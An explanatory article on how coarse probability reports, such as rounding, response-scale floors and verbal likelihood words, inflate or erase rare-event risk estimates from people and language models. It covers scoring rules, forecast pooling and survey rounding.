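# Coarse probability reports and the distortion of rare-event risk estimates from AI systems

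## What makes a probability report coarse

A probability report is a statement, in figures or words, of how likely an event is. Weather services, insurers and doctors issue such reports every day, and people now also request them from language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A report is coarse when the reporter uses so few values that different beliefs produce the same answer. This does little harm near the middle of the scale, where saying 60% when 58% would be closer makes almost no difference. It causes problems for rare events, defined here as events with a probability below 1%.

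Suppose an operator asks a model for the chance that a flight ends in an accident, and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If the model uses only whole percentages and everyday words, it can answer "0%", "1%" or "very unlikely". The answer "1%" is a hundred times too high. This is inflation, where a small probability is reported as larger than it is because it falls below the lowest non-zero value the reporter uses. The answer "0%" is erasure, which removes the risk from any calculation that uses the number. Readers can also erase a risk by treating a small figure as zero. "Very unlikely" is true, but it would also naturally describe a chance of 1 in 50, so the reader has to guess how small the risk is.

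Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, quotes a speech from 2000 in which NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, proposed to cut the chance of a major Space Shuttle failure from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, and eventually to 1 in 1,000,000. In whole percentages, 1 in 200 is on the boundary between rounding to 0% and rounding to 1%. Both targets round to 0%, so a manager who saw only whole percentages could not tell the interim goal from the final one.

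A credence is the degree of belief that a person or model holds, and a report is the number or word they give. The two can differ. One engineer may think a risk is 1 in 10,000 but write 1% because the form has no room for decimals, while her colleague writes 1% because he thinks the risk is 1 in 100. A single answer cannot distinguish these cases, so an investigator has to ask again in another format, or ask about a second risk that ought to get a different number.

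### Writing small probabilities

The usual notations for probability differ in how finely they distinguish values near zero. Odds are the ratio of the chance that an event happens, p, to the chance that it does not, 1 − p. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p / (1 − p)), and equal 0 when p is 50%.

| Percentage | 1 in X | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
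| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

1% and 0.01% are less than one percentage point apart, but on the log-odds scale they are 4.6 apart, about as far as 50% is from 1%. The better scale depends on what is at stake, but the logarithmic one is more useful for deciding whether a risk is a hundred times too large. Ritchie wanted the general public to use a simpler logarithmic measure, −log₁₀(p), on which certainty is 0, the Shuttle's 1 in 200 is 2.3 and the 1-in-10,000 goal is 4.0. The values for independent events add up, so people could build unfamiliar risks out of familiar ones.

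### Grids, words and floors

Rounding to a grid is the most familiar kind of coarseness. The grid is the set of values a reporter actually uses, which can be far smaller than the set the question allows. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model gave between 15 and 28 different values. On a grid of whole percentages, credences from 0.5% to 1.5% all become 1%, and anything smaller becomes 0%. On a grid of multiples of five, a credence of 2% also becomes 0%.

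Verbal probabilities (likelihoods stated in words) are coarse because they sort probabilities into a small number of categories. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret them, uses eleven expressions that run from "impossible" to "certain". Only three of these, "very unlikely", "improbable" and "unlikely", fall between "impossible" and "possible", so those three have to cover every rare event. The size of the resulting error depends on how someone later converts the word back into a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in one of five words. Each word stood for an interval 20 percentage points wide, and the researchers converted it back by taking the midpoint. That was reasonable for testing how well GPT-3 could judge its own answers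 to arithmetic questions, but the same conversion would turn a 1-in-10,000 accident risk into 10%.

The limit can also come from the response scale, the required format for answers. A floor is the smallest non-zero probability that a reporter or a scale will give. The forecasting platform Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. If a forecaster's credence is 0.01%, the lowest probability she can enter is 0.1%, which is ten times too high. Because the Metaculus scale excludes zero, it can only inflate a risk below its floor. A whole-percentage scale has a floor of 1% but also allows 0%, so it can either inflate such a risk or round it down to zero.

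In practice these limits overlap, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to change the response format. If the reporter gives decimals once the form accepts them, the scale was the constraint. If the answer is still 1%, the reporter may be rounding to a limited set of values, or its credence may be 1%.

### What coarseness is not

A term is vague when it has no clear boundaries. "Very unlikely" is both coarse and vague, since it has no fixed upper limit. The lowest of the five words in the GPT-3 experiment is coarse but not vague, because it is defined as 0 to 20%.

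An honest interval differs from a coarse report because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. An analyst who writes "between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000" gives a wide range, and its width reflects her evidence. When reports are limited to whole percentages, "1%" also covers a range, but a reader who does not know about the limit cannot see that range.

The confusion with miscalibration matters most. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events happen. Formally, a reporter is calibrated if

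P(event happens | report = p) = p

for every value p that the reporter uses. If a model says "1%" about 500 flights and five of them end in accidents, its reports are calibrated at that value, as far as 500 flights can show. Nothing in the definition requires many values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is no help in picking out the wrong answers.

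The same thing can happen with rare events, where it is more dangerous. If 9,000 flights each carry a 0.01% risk of an accident and another 1,000 each carry a 9.91% risk, the expected number of accidents is 0.9 plus 99.1, or 100 in 10,000 flights. A model that assigns a 1% risk to every flight is therefore calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the safe flights from the dangerous ones, whose risk is nearly a thousand times higher.

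A constant forecast usually lacks what statisticians call sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximal sharpness subject to calibration. They note that forecasts taken straight from the historical average are calibrated by construction but often not sharp. Coarse forecasts can still be sharp, since a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% uses just two values but is as sharp as possible.

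A report can also give a very small probability and be badly wrong. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that 1 in 100,000 would mean launching a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. The figure Goldin gave in 2000 for a major failure, 1 in 200, is 500 times management's number. Management's estimate was wrong even though no floor or whole-percentage grid limited it, and the engineers' round "1 in 100" was much better.

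### Scoring a report

Calibration checks are often coarse too, because they pool forecasts into bins. Dai and Wang used ten equal bins by default, so any report from 0% up to about 10% falls in the lowest bin. A scoring rule avoids bins by scoring each forecast separately.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts of rain, where rain fell on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, although a constant 30% is perfectly calibrated on those ten cases, so the score also gives credit for telling wet periods from dry ones. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain,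 which makes his figures twice what the formula above gives.)

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of a rare event, even when they differ a hundredfold. If a flight lands safely, a forecast that gave a 1% chance of an accident scores 0.0001, and one that gave 0.01% scores almost 0. If there is an accident, the two forecasts score 0.9801 and 0.9998.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

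LS = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

With the logarithmic score, higher is better and 0 is perfect. After an accident, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.01% scores −9.2, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. After a safe landing, the same forecasts score −0.01, −0.0001 and 0. One accident after a 0% forecast therefore outweighs any number of safe landings. Metaculus prevents this by limiting how extreme a forecast can be. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, uses the Brier score.

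Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true credence. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which the score equals the probability placed on the actual outcome. For the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, the honest answer of 17% would score 0.72 on average under that rule, while a false 5% would score 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest answer averages −0.45 and the false one −0.54. But even a proper rule can only score answers that the scale accepts. If the scale stops at 0.1%, a forecaster with a credence of 0.01% gets her best expected score by entering 0.1%, which overstates the risk she believes in.

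### Where a language model's number comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher who wants a number from the model can either ask it to write one or look at those probabilities.

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes out in its answer. Dai and Wang told their models to answer a question and then give their confidence as an integer between two bounds. The model generates a figure such as "1%" as text, so its training text can limit which figures it produces. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on confidence labels in whole percentages, so no label lay between 0% and 1%. Their results suggested that the model would produce a given percentage only if that exact figure had appeared in the training data.

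The token probability is the probability that the model assigns internally to the next piece of text. A researcher can ask whether the flight will end in an accident and read off the probability of "Yes". That value isn't restricted to a grid, so it might be 0.0001 or 0.00003, but it is less clear what it measures. Lin and colleagues point out that such probabilities express uncertainty about wording. If a claim has many possible paraphrases, each one may get a low probability even when the model's credence in the claim is very high. To get around this, they also tried adding "True/false" after the model's answer and reading the probability of "True". Even then, a small probability on the unlikely word is not guaranteed to equal the model's credence in a rare event.

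Researchers disagree about which signal is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions, and shows that which signal performs better can change with the method of comparison, even when the model's answers stay the same. Most users cannot choose between the signals because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, they see only the generated text.

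There is some direct evidence that a model's report can differ from what it represents internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds well-calibrated information about whether an answer is correct along one direction in a model's internal activity, and the verbalized confidence along another, nearly at right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). This supports distinguishing credence from report in models as well as in people. It does not show that models hold a fine-grained credence about accidents, because the study, like most work on confidence, concerns the chance that the model's own answer is right. A model could, for example, be 90% confident in the answer "1 in 10,000".

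Reading internal probabilities does not always remove the floor, either. In one comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's confidence statement with "0." and reads the probabilities P(d) of the ten digits that could follow. It then computes the average

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

in which each digit stands for the middle of its interval. The result varies smoothly, but it can never fall below 0.05, even if the model puts all its weight on the digit 0. For judging whether quiz answers are right, that is a minor defect. Applied to the flight, the same formula could not return anything lower than 1 in 20.

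## How rounding inflates or erases a small probability

Rounding moves a probability by a small absolute amount, but for a rare event that amount can be many times the probability itself. Let p be the credence, r the report and d the step of the grid, which is 0.01 for whole percentages. A reporter who rounds to the nearest grid value is never off by more than half a step:

|r − p| ≤ d/2

Dividing both sides by p gives a limit on the relative error:

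|r − p| / p ≤ d/(2p)

The first limit is the same everywhere on the scale. The second grows as p shrinks, as the table shows for whole percentages.

| Credence | Limit on relative error | Nearest whole percentage | Effect of a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | none |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | none |
| 0.6% | 83% | 1% | 1.7 times too high |
| 0.1% | 500% | 0% | 10 times too high |
| 0.01% | 5,000% | 0% | 100 times too high |

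Rounding to the nearest whole percent turns every credence below 0.5% into 0%. The relative error is then 100%, whether the credence was 1 in 300 or 1 in 3 billion. The same rounding can at most double a credence, which happens when 0.5% is rounded up to 1%.

Rounding can inflate a small probability a hundredfold only if reports have a floor above 0%, either because the form does not accept 0% or because the reporter is unwilling to write it. A floor of d raises any smaller credence p to d, which multiplies it by d/p.

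niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, proposes measuring the precision of forecasts in log-odds instead of percentage points. On that scale, going from 1 in 10,000 to zero is an infinite move.

### A $10 million loss

Suppose an accident would cost $10 million and its true probability is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is the probability times the cost, or $1,000. Reporting the probability as 1% raises the estimated loss to $100,000, and reporting it as 0% lowers the estimate to zero.

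A safeguard that removed the risk entirely would be worth $1,000. A manager who believes the 1% report would pay up to $100,000 for it and could waste $99,000, while one who believes the 0% report would refuse it at any price and could lose $1,000 of expected value. Inflating the risk could therefore cost 99 times as much here, in expected money, as erasing it.

That comparison assumes that losing $10 million is exactly ten thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. It is worse than that for a firm that the accident would bankrupt, which makes erasure more serious. An erased probability is also harder to notice than an inflated one. If the possible loss rises to $10 billion, the true expected loss rises to $1 million, but the expected loss calculated from a report of 0% is still zero, so the higher stakes give the manager no reason to recheck the estimate. With the 1% report, the expected loss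 becomes $100 million, and someone will probably ask where the 1% came from.

### How scores treat the two errors

If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports r, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term is the part that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the excess, the price of reporting something other than p. For the logarithmic score, the expected excess loss is

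p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With p at 1 in 10,000, the two formulas give these values:

| Report | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000008 | 0.00067 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00000001 | 0.00036 |
| 0% | 0.00000001 | infinite |

Under squared error, the excess loss from reporting 1% is nearly 10,000 times the excess from reporting 0%. The logarithmic score reverses this order, but only because of the infinite loss in the last row, which occurs only if there is an accident. A test of 100 such flights has a 99% chance of including no accidents, in which case a forecaster who always reports 0% gets a perfect result on both scores.

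Evaluators rarely accept the infinite loss that a logarithmic score gives a wrong forecast of 0 or 1. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the Brier score on data from Good Judgment Open, where forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are "not uncommon". It notes that a logarithmic score would require adjusting these forecasts, with little to justify one adjustment over another.

Replacing a zero forecast with a small probability can give a forecaster who ruled out an outcome a better score than one who gave it a slight chance. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) scores survey forecasts of eurozone inflation, in which forecasters spread their probability over ranges of possible values. Occasionally inflation landed in a range to which a forecaster had given zero, and the paper replaced that zero with 1% after the fact. A forecaster who had given the range 0.1% would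 score −6.9, while one who had given it zero would score −4.6.

A floor on probabilities in the scoring rule causes a related problem. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast by reinforcement learning, considers a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Under this score, an honest report of 1 in 10,000 does as well as a report of zero if the accident happens and slightly worse if it doesn't. Reporting zero therefore does better on average, so the score is no longer proper. *AlphaBet* specifies the Brier score for its experiments. That score needs no floor, but a model trained on it would gain only 0.00000001 per question on average by learning to report 1 in 10,000 instead of zero.

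A much lower floor keeps the distortion small but does not restore the original order. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises reports of zero to one in a million before taking logarithms. In the flight example, that zero adds 0.00036 nats to the average loss, about a twenty-sixth of what a 1% report adds. The zero would score worse on average than the 1% report only if the floor were below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵. So for a risk of 1 in 10,000, the logarithmic score as people compute it in practice rates a report of zero better than a report of 1%, just as squared error does.

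Other evaluators set the floor so high that it inflates the forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages the forecasts of several language models and then raises any result below 5% to 5%, so that the logarithmic score stays finite. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament and included whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public by July 2025. The results were much the same without the adjustment. For the flight, however, 5% is 500 times too high. The 0.1% floor that Metaculus sets for its own forecasters would worsen the expected logarithmic score for the flight by about a seventy-fifth as much.

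Wrongly recorded outcomes also pull the best report away from the true probability, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows for the logarithmic score. If a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly, the chance that the record shows an accident is

η + (1 − 2η)p

and a proper score rewards the forecaster for reporting that number. With 1% of outcomes wrong and a true risk of 1 in 10,000, it is 1.01%. A forecaster who always rounds such risks up to 1% would then look almost perfect.

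Calculating any of these excess scores requires knowing the true probability p, which is unknown for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by asking 24 language models about simulated worlds that researchers can replay to estimate p. On its questions about unlikely events, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%. Rounding to whole percentages cannot produce errors this large, so it cannot fully explain them.

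### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, needed to compare methods for estimating how often a language model produces a given rare output. The true rates ran from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and some methods returned exactly zero. They proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which belongs to a family with the general form

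L(p, r) = ∫ₚʳ (t − p) ω(t) dt

The integral runs along the probability scale from the truth p to the report r. At each point t it adds the distance from the truth, multiplied by a weight ω(t). If the weight is constant, the result is squared error, up to a constant factor. If the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which rises steeply near zero, the result is the excess logarithmic loss in the table above. Parulekar and Liu use

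ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

The exponent α controls how steeply the weight rises near zero. The shift ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the weight finite at zero, so a report of zero gets a large loss instead of an infinite one.

The average over many events weights each loss by p^(α−2). This cancels most of the effect of the event's probability, so a tenfold error counts about the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. An optional second factor, p^(−γ), gives the rarest events extra weight.

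The main simple alternative is log squared error, (ln r − ln p)², which grows with the number of factors of ten between the reported probability r and the true probability p.

| Property | Squared error | Log squared error | Shifted-Power Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by a given factor costs the same at any rarity | no | yes | approximately |
| Finite when the report is zero | yes | no | yes |
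| Can make underestimates cost more than overestimates | no | no | yes, through α |
| Proper | yes | no | yes |

Log squared error is improper because forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting a geometric mean instead of their actual probability. Suppose an engineer thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Her probability of a failure is the average of the two, 0.505%, but she would minimize her expected log squared error by reporting 0.1%, about a fifth of that.

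At α = 1.5, over- and underestimates by the same factor have equal loss. With this α and ε = 10⁻⁸, the weighted loss in the flight example is 16 for a report of 1% and 196 for a report of zero, so zero is now the worse answer. But if ε is 10⁻⁴, as large as the risk, the losses become 15 and 0.3, and zero again has the lower loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to a hundredth of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest error factor of interest. If that factor is 100, their rule gives the 10⁻⁸ used here. In their tests, varying ε over four orders of magnitude did not change the ranking of methods.

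The ranking of methods changed with α. At 1.5, a method with little bias generally did best. At 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate moved ahead of it. Parulekar and Liu recommend values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where people may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a danger. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much worse it is to erase a small probability than to inflate it, and two reasonable evaluators could rank different methods first.

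The loss is also useful only in a narrow range of cases so far. Parulekar and Liu knew the true probabilities because earlier researchers had run small language models on more than four billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, an output with a rate of 1 in a billion would have appeared only about four times. Nobody has a comparable count for a war or a new kind of industrial accident.

### Chains, sums and repetitions

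Risk assessments usually combine several probabilities, and the combination can make a rounding error much larger.

Rounding errors multiply across a chain of events. Suppose a disaster requires three failures in a row, and each has a 0.1% chance given the failures before it. The chance of all three is 0.001³, or 1 in a billion. If an analyst enters 1% for each step, the estimate is 1 in a million, a thousand times too high. Rounding to the nearest whole percent instead makes each step 0%, and a single 0% step makes the whole estimate zero, however likely the other steps are.

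When an assessment reports every small probability as at least 1%, the estimated total risk depends on how many separate hazards it lists. A hundred mutually exclusive hazards, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, have a combined chance of 1%. With the 1% floor, they add up to 100%, which implies that disaster is certain. Splitting one hazard into two would push the total to 101%. If the hazards are independent instead, the floor raises the estimated chance of at least one from just under 1% to 63%.

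Requiring the answers to add up to 100%, as Metaculus does on multiple-choice questions, reveals the inflation but doesn't correct it. With "none of these" at its correct 99%, the hundred inflated hazards bring the total to 199%. Scaling every answer down in proportion still leaves the hazards with about 50%, fifty times their correct total of 1%.

Repetition can turn a risk that looks negligible into a likely event. If a system fails once in a million uses and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is

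1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and about one failure is expected. A report of 0% per use implies that the system will never fail. A report of 1% implies about 10,000 failures, and a 99% chance of seeing the first one within 459 uses. Language models answer enough queries for this calculation to matter, and Parulekar and Liu give it as one reason to estimate very small probabilities in the first place.

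The formula holds only if failures are independent, though. Suppose the one-in-a-million figure is instead an engineer's credence that the design has a flaw that would make every use fail. Then the risk of any failure is one in a million, whether the design is used once or a million times. Rounding that credence up to 1% overstates the risk by a factor of 10,000, regardless of the number of uses.

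### Pooling a panel that contains zeros

Organizations often combine answers from several people or several runs of a model. The usual methods are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds and converting back to a probability. Zeros among the answers affect these methods very differently.

If five experts have credences in an accident of 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 2%, their reports rounded to whole percentages are 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 2%. The table shows the pooled estimate from the original credences and from the rounded reports under four ways of handling the zeros.

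| Method | Original credences | Zeros kept | Zeros changed to 0.0001% | Zeros changed to 0.1% | Zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.66% | 1.5% |
| Median | 0.30% | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.15% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

The mean barely changes unless someone drops the zeros. The median goes to zero because more than half the panel rounded down. The geometric mean would be zero even if only one expert had rounded down, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". An analyst can avoid the veto by replacing or dropping the zeros, but then the pooled estimate mostly reflects that choice. For the same five reports, it ranges from 0.005% to 1.4%, a factor of about 300. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the formula divides zero by zero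 and gives no answer, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) note in *Every pooling rule has its world*.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the geometric mean on the grounds that it gives small probabilities more weight than the arithmetic mean does. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric mean pools 0.1% and 50% to about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is 25%. If the expert who said 0.1% had good evidence, the arithmetic mean discards most of it. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that one unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, but can move an average of many probabilities only slightly. Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts' views on three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, pool to 32.5% each, for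 a total of 97.5%.

The mean, however, can inflate small probabilities. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. If one member of a panel never reports less than 1%, the mean cannot fall below 1% divided by the size of the panel, so a panel of ten cannot report a joint risk of less than 1 in 1,000.

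The right method depends on what the numbers represent. Tammet and colleagues show that the mean is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, and that the geometric mean is correct when, for example, the reports repeat the same evidence. Neither condition covers a zero that means "less than half a percent". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a more general reason to use the mean for repeated runs of one model. It proves that the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The proof does not extend to averaged log-odds.

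However, commenters on the essay report that medians and averaged log-odds have consistently beaten the mean on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. But Metaculus does not accept zeros, so its data cannot show how these methods perform on a panel with zeros. For rounded reports of rare events, the mean seems the safer default, as long as the panel has no high floor. Collecting unrounded credences would be better than any of these methods.

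Extremizing, which moves a forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, does not fix the problem either. A factor of 2 turns 1% into 1 in 9,802, which happens to be almost exactly right for the flight. But it also turns a colleague's 1% into 1 in 9,802 when the colleague really meant 1%, and it leaves a report of zero at zero. Tammet and colleagues find that such a correction is exact when the log-odds of every report are distorted by the same factor, but a floor on reported probabilities distorts the smallest credences most.

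### When rounding errors cancel

The mean of the five rounded reports was correct because rounding 0.6% up to 1% offset rounding the smaller credences down to 0%. Rounding errors routinely cancel like this in the middle of the scale. If credences are spread evenly between neighboring grid values, as many round up as down, and the average error is zero. The error in each report then has a standard deviation of d/√12, where d is the grid spacing, or about 0.29 percentage points for whole percentages. For the mean of 100 independent reports, the standard deviation is only about 0.03 percentage points.

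niplav found that rounding improved the scores of some small sets of forecasts because it happened to move a forecast toward the outcome that occurred. In one case, the logarithmic score improved from −0.29 to −0.26. In a set of 2,000 forecasts, these chance effects mostly canceled out, and the score got steadily worse as the rounding became coarser.

When credences near zero are rounded to the nearest percent, the errors cancel only if enough credences between 0.5% and 1% round up to offset the lower ones that round down to zero. A set of rare events may have none in that range. If 10,000 flights each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident, the expected number of accidents is one. Rounding each risk to the nearest percent lowers that forecast to zero, while a 1% floor raises it to 100. Under either method, every error has the same sign, so the total error grows in proportion to the number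 of flights instead of averaging out.

Real risks vary more than that, often over several orders of magnitude. Suppose the credences are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, which gives a mean of 0.109%. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage reduces 92% of them to zero, but the mean only falls to 0.075%, about 31% too low, because the largest risks contribute most of the total and many of those round up. With a 1% floor, every report is 1% and the mean is about nine times too high. An insurer who needs only the total might accept the 31% error, but a safety engineer could not accept that rounding, because most of the risks on her list would be reported as zero.

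## How people round, and whether finer numbers carry information

Surveys that ask for a percent chance usually accept any whole number from 0 to 100, but most people use only a few of them. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks dozens of such questions every two years. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, tallied the answers from 2002 to 2014. The table gives the results for three questions.

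| Answer | Living to 75 or more | Moving to a nursing home | Paying over $8,000 in medical costs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 20.4% | 42.6% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 21.9% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Other multiples of 10 | 39.0% | 26.8% | 41.9% |
| Other multiples of 5 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Any other number | 1.4% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| No answer | 3.8% | 5.9% | 0.9% |

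The few answers that aren't multiples of five are nearly all below 25% or above 75%. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. People seem to notice that a few percentage points matter more near zero, but the scale has no options between 0% and 1%.

Rounding habits are fairly stable. When Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents by the finest kind of number they used, about 80% were in the same or a neighboring category two years later. People with more education or higher cognitive scores tended to round less.

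A round number could mean that the person is unsure, or only that round numbers are easier to say. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, examined a German survey in which households divided 100% among several ranges of future inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five. When asked why they had rounded, 41% of the 2,174 who answered said the round values were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify, and 14% said they were uncertain. The households that cited uncertainty spread their probabilities no more widely than the others did. People may not know why they round, but if the largest group is right, their beliefs are often coarse to begin with, and a finer response scale would not change that.

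### From an answer to an interval

An answer of 30% does not show whether the person would have considered saying 28%. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed inferring how a person rounds from her other answers. If all her answers are multiples of ten, and at least one is not 0, 50 or 100, the researcher assumes she rounds to the nearest ten, and her 30% becomes the interval from 25% to 35%. If one of her other answers is 15%, the researcher assumes she rounds to the nearest five, and the interval shrinks to 27.5–32.5%. The researcher then works with the intervals without assuming where in each one the true credence lies.

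Applied to an answer of 0%, the same reasoning gives intervals that look narrow but are very wide for a rare event:

| Respondent rounds to the nearest | "0%" can mean anything up to |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 5% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| 10% | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

Credences of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, a 50-fold difference, both fit all three intervals, including the one for the most careful respondent. The method therefore shows that a reported zero need not mean zero, but it cannot recover the size of the risk.

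Giustinelli and colleagues refined the rule because people round differently in different parts of the scale. Suppose someone answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. The original rule treats every answer as rounded to the nearest five, because all four are multiples of five. The refined rule takes into account that the only answers that aren't multiples of ten, 5 and 85, are near the ends of the scale. It therefore gives 5% the interval 2.5–7.5% but gives 30% the wider interval 25–35%. It also requires at least two fine answers before it classifies someone as a fine rounder. That caution makes sense, because an interval that is too narrow may leave out what the person believes, which is worse than losing some information by making it too wide.

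Neither rule can detect an answer that doesn't reflect a belief. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, objects that under Manski and Molinari's rule, a single answer of 10 or 15 elsewhere in the survey is enough for a person's "50" to count as a belief accurate to within a few points.

### When "50" means "I don't know"

Several surveys have found that suspiciously many people give a 50% chance to fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the spike at 50% appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options written out. If people had really believed the chance was one in two, they should have given that answer in both formats. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people were using "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense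 of having no idea. The answers chosen from the scale weren't necessarily well informed, though, since changing the format doesn't teach people anything about the risk.

Gouret tested whether answers of 50% in a stock market survey were consistent with people's other answers. The survey first asked for the lowest and highest values that a $1,000 investment might have after a year, and then for the chance that it would exceed various amounts. Someone who says the lowest possible value is $600 should be almost certain that the investment will be worth more than $500, so an answer of 50% would contradict what he said earlier. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s conveyed no information.

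A small share of such answers is enough to ruin the average for a rare event. If a share s of respondents say 50% because they have no idea, and everyone else correctly says p, the mean is

s × 50% + (1 − s) × p

If p is 1 in 10,000 and one respondent in a hundred is uninformed, the mean is 0.51%, or 51 times p. If one in ten is uninformed, the mean is 5.01%, or 501 times p. The mean then mostly measures the share of uninformed respondents, and it would hardly change if the true risk fell to 1 in a million.

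If more than half of the respondents put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and the rest say 50%, the median is still 1 in 10,000. But people who can only answer in whole percentages may well round 1 in 10,000 down to 0%. If nine in ten do so and the tenth says 50%, the median is 0% and the mean is 5%. A newspaper could then report no risk if it used the median, or a risk 500 times too high if it used the mean.

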